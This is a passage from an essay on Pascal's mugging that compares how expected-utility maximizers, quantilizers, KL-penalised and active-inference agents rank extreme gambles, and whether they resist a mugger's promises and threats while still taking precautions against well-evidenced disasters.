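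The mugger objects that Pascal could dismiss any small risk in this way. But the stranger's argument applies only when a matching opposite possibility cancels the risk, and ordinary risks don't have one. If Pascal fears that the mugger will knock him out, stepping back makes that less likely, and no opposite possibility cancels the benefit. Hiller and Hasan also accept that the slight climate harm from a car journey counts.

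This reply needs the same exact balance of probabilities as the simpler reply from Yudkowsky's readers. Suppose the agent thinks a reward of $10^{20}$ units has a probability of about $10^{-12}$ whether it pays or refuses. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability by more than $10^{-20}$, so the probabilities for paying and refusing must agree to within one part in 100 million. The mugger's words are evidence, and they very likely favour one side by more than that.

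Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words may be a reason to refuse. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so trying to get one is evidence against having those powers. That may well be right about muggers in alleys, but it is a claim about probabilities. It doesn't protect an agent that believes paying helps on balance, as it does in the standard offer.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

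Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble also arises without expected utility. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and dies that night.

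Any theory that ranks such prospects must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any certain payoff and any positive probability, some larger payoff with that probability is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

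The proof follows the devil's exchanges, starting with a guaranteed payoff. If the theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes up for each slight decrease in probability, and a finite number of decreases can reach any positive probability, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

An expected-utility maximizer is reckless if its utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one. The same holds for losses, with a floor. Ordinary risk aversion does not avoid the choice between recklessness and timidity. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the agent adjusts probabilities with a function $r$ before using them. With $r(p)=p^2$, the promise needed to persuade the agent rises from $10^{12}$ to $10^{24}$, but the mugger can name that number too. The threat needed falls to $5\times10^{11}$,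 because the theory gives bad outcomes more weight.

Timidity has a drawback even for payoffs that are unlikely to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed repeatedly. Each change saves ten times as many lives in the same 99% of winning cases and one fewer in the other 1%, which looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can still rank the final raffle no higher than the original.

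The table places the agents according to how they rank prospects.

| Agent | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded maximizer, KL-penalised control | reckless | reckless |
| Exact conditioning with an exponential | reckless | timid |
| Risk-averse control as inference | timid | reckless |
| Active inference, infinite list of distinct outcomes | timid | reckless |
| Sigmoid likelihood, fixed return target, active inference on a fixed scale | timid | timid |
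| Quantilizer or KL budget, with unbounded utility | reckless ranking, limited action | reckless ranking, limited action |

A pure imitator has no place in the table, because it predicts actions without ranking prospects.

Random choice makes the last row hard to interpret. A quantilizer may rank paying the mugger above refusing and still refuse 9,999 times in 10,000. It is reckless if we treat its ranking as its preferences, but it can be intransitive if we go by its most frequent choice instead. Suppose a quantilizer with $q=1/2$ chooses between pairs of the devil's first three tickets, and its default policy gives them weights of 9, 4 and 2, with the 9 on the certain year.

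| Pair | Default chance of the higher-ranked ticket | Quantilizer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or 1 year | 31% | 62% |
| 100 years or 10 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years or 1 year | 18% | 36% |

It usually chooses 10 years over 1 and 100 over 10, but usually chooses 1 over 100. A KL-penalised agent can't have circular preferences like these, because it gives every ticket a single score, which is the ticket's scaled utility plus the logarithm of its weight.

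One could also do without a theory for such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people got by without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox. The designer of an artificial agent is less free to do this, because the agent needs some rule for every situation it encounters.

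### The same utility function in another notation

It is tempting to ask whether a resistant inference agent is "really" a maximizer. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows that the answer is always yes in a trivial sense. Take any policy, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the policy takes action }a\text{ after history }h,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

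The policy maximizes this utility. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that follows a list of randomly generated actions. A quantilizer also maximizes a utility of this kind once its random draws are fixed.

For a useful comparison, the utility function should depend on what happens in the world, such as losing 1 unit or receiving $L$, and the agent should use it to choose. This excludes functions that simply list the agent's actions. By that standard, three of the resistant agents have bounded utility functions: the sigmoid agent, the agent with a fixed return target, and the active inference agent with fixed preferences over a finite list of outcomes.

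A maximizer that uses these functions gets the same protection. It may do better, because it doesn't randomise. With an even default, the sigmoid agent pays the mugger 35% of the time, while a maximizer of the same sigmoid never pays.

Quantilizers and agents with a KL budget don't fit this description. A maximizer that ranks paying above refusing has no reason to refuse most of the time. If it ranks them equally, it has no reason to pay with a probability of one in 10,000 rather than any other. Quantilizers and agents with a KL budget can keep an unbounded utility function because their limit applies to the policy.

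### Is it a fault to violate independence?

Expected utility theory rests on four conditions about preferences between lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Under independence, mixing the same chance of any lottery C into both of two lotteries A and B should not change which is better. A lottery between two outcomes can therefore never be better than both.

KL-penalised control breaks this rule if its objective expresses preferences over lotteries between actions. In Branwen's coin flip, accepting 73% of the time scores higher than always accepting, and always refusing scores lower still. A quantilizer does not break the rule in the same way, because it ranks lotteries by expected utility and its cap only restricts which ones it may choose.

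The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom in *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the theorem behind expected utility.) Garrabrant's agents have several utility functions and maximize the geometric average of the expected utilities. For example, a couple might have to choose between two cities, each with a utility of 0.9 for one partner and 0.1 for the other, but with a different partner favored in each. Either city scores $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$. Tossing a coin to choose the city gives each partner an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss also scores 0.5. The couple therefore strictly prefer the toss, which seems reasonable if they care about fairness.

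The standard defence of independence is that violating it can lead an agent into a series of choices that leaves it worse off than another series would have. Once the coin has landed, the chosen city scores 0.3 and another toss would score 0.5, so the couple would pay for another toss, then another, and end up with the same chances as before but less money. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* is about arguments of this kind.

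The couple can avoid the loss by sticking to the first toss. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that an agent can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. The usual objection to the axiom is that it also rules out preferences that many sensible people have. In the Allais paradox, people often prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so independence rules out holding both preferences.

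Garrabrant's appeal to fairness doesn't apply to quantilizers, which randomise because their designers don't fully trust the utility function, but the argument about later choices does. A quantilizer that drew again whenever it disliked the result would eventually pay the mugger. It has to act on its first draw, and its cap has to apply to whole plans, as the earlier ten-step scheme showed. Under those conditions, randomising is not a fault in itself.

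An unbounded maximizer can fall into a similar trap even if it satisfies independence. Beckstead and Thomas consider two separate St. Petersburg games, each with infinite expected utility. Whatever finite prize the agent wins in the first game, it would rather play the second, so it would always pay to exchange its winnings for the second game, even though neither game was better at the start.

### A well-evidenced disaster

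A protection is too strong if it also stops the agent from preventing a real disaster. Suppose good evidence shows a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million units, and a precaution that uses up 10 units would remove the risk. Doing nothing loses 1,000 units on average, so taking the precaution is much better.

In the table, the inference agents with a default policy have a default probability of one half for taking the precaution and one in a million for paying a mugger. The temperature is 1, and the two middle columns show the results of the promise and threat tests.

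| Agent | Resists promises | Resists threats | Takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded maximizer | no | no | always |
| Maximizer, utility within ±1,000 | yes | yes | never |
| Maximizer, utility within ±1 million | yes | yes | always |
| Maximizer, tail discounting at $10^{-10}$ | yes | yes | always |
| Exact conditioning | no | yes | once in 22,000 times |
| KL-penalised control | no | no | practically always |
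| Risk-averse control as inference, $\eta=1$ | yes | no | practically always |
| Sigmoid likelihood | yes | yes | once in 11,000 times |
| Fixed target: lose less than 100 units | yes | yes | 50.03% |
| Active inference, log-preferences within ±1 million | yes | yes | practically always |
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | yes | yes | 72% |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | yes | yes | always |

The limit of 1,000 units that defeated the mugger is too tight here. The maximizer counts the disaster as a loss of 1,000 units, so its expected loss from the risk is only 1 unit, less than it would lose by taking the precaution. It takes the precaution only if the floor is below −10,000. Any floor above $-10^{12}$ still defeats the threat in the standard offer, so the floors that work in both cases span eight orders of magnitude.

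The threshold of $10^{-10}$ causes no difficulty either, although the simple rule that ignores each improbable outcome separately could fail. If the disaster had 20 million possible causes, each with a probability of $5\times10^{-11}$, an agent that listed them one by one would ignore them all. Tail discounting avoids this by adding up their probabilities. In response to the worry about neglected disasters, Razdan says that most serious risks are far more likely than a failure of the agent's reasoning, and that specialists can assess the rest with a different threshold.

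The defences that work through beliefs do not block the precaution. A leverage penalty lowers only the starting credence, and the evidence has already raised the estimated risk to 1 in 1,000. Hiller and Hasan's reply doesn't apply, because the precaution is not as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it.

With either exact conditioning or the sigmoid, the agent neglects the danger, because the precaution's certain loss of 10 units counts as near-certain failure and the disaster as only slightly worse. Stretching the sigmoid's scale by a factor of 100,000 makes the precaution the better choice, but the agent still takes it only 50.02% of the time. A maximizer using the stretched sigmoid would take it every time. The fixed-target agent is also nearly indifferent, because the precaution raises its chance of success only from 99.9% to 100%. If its target were to lose nothing, it would never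 take the precaution.

As in the evidence test, the quantilizer does well only because its default policy already separates the good case from the mugging. If the default policy almost never took precautions, the quantilizer and the agent with the KL budget would rarely take this one, no matter how good the evidence was.
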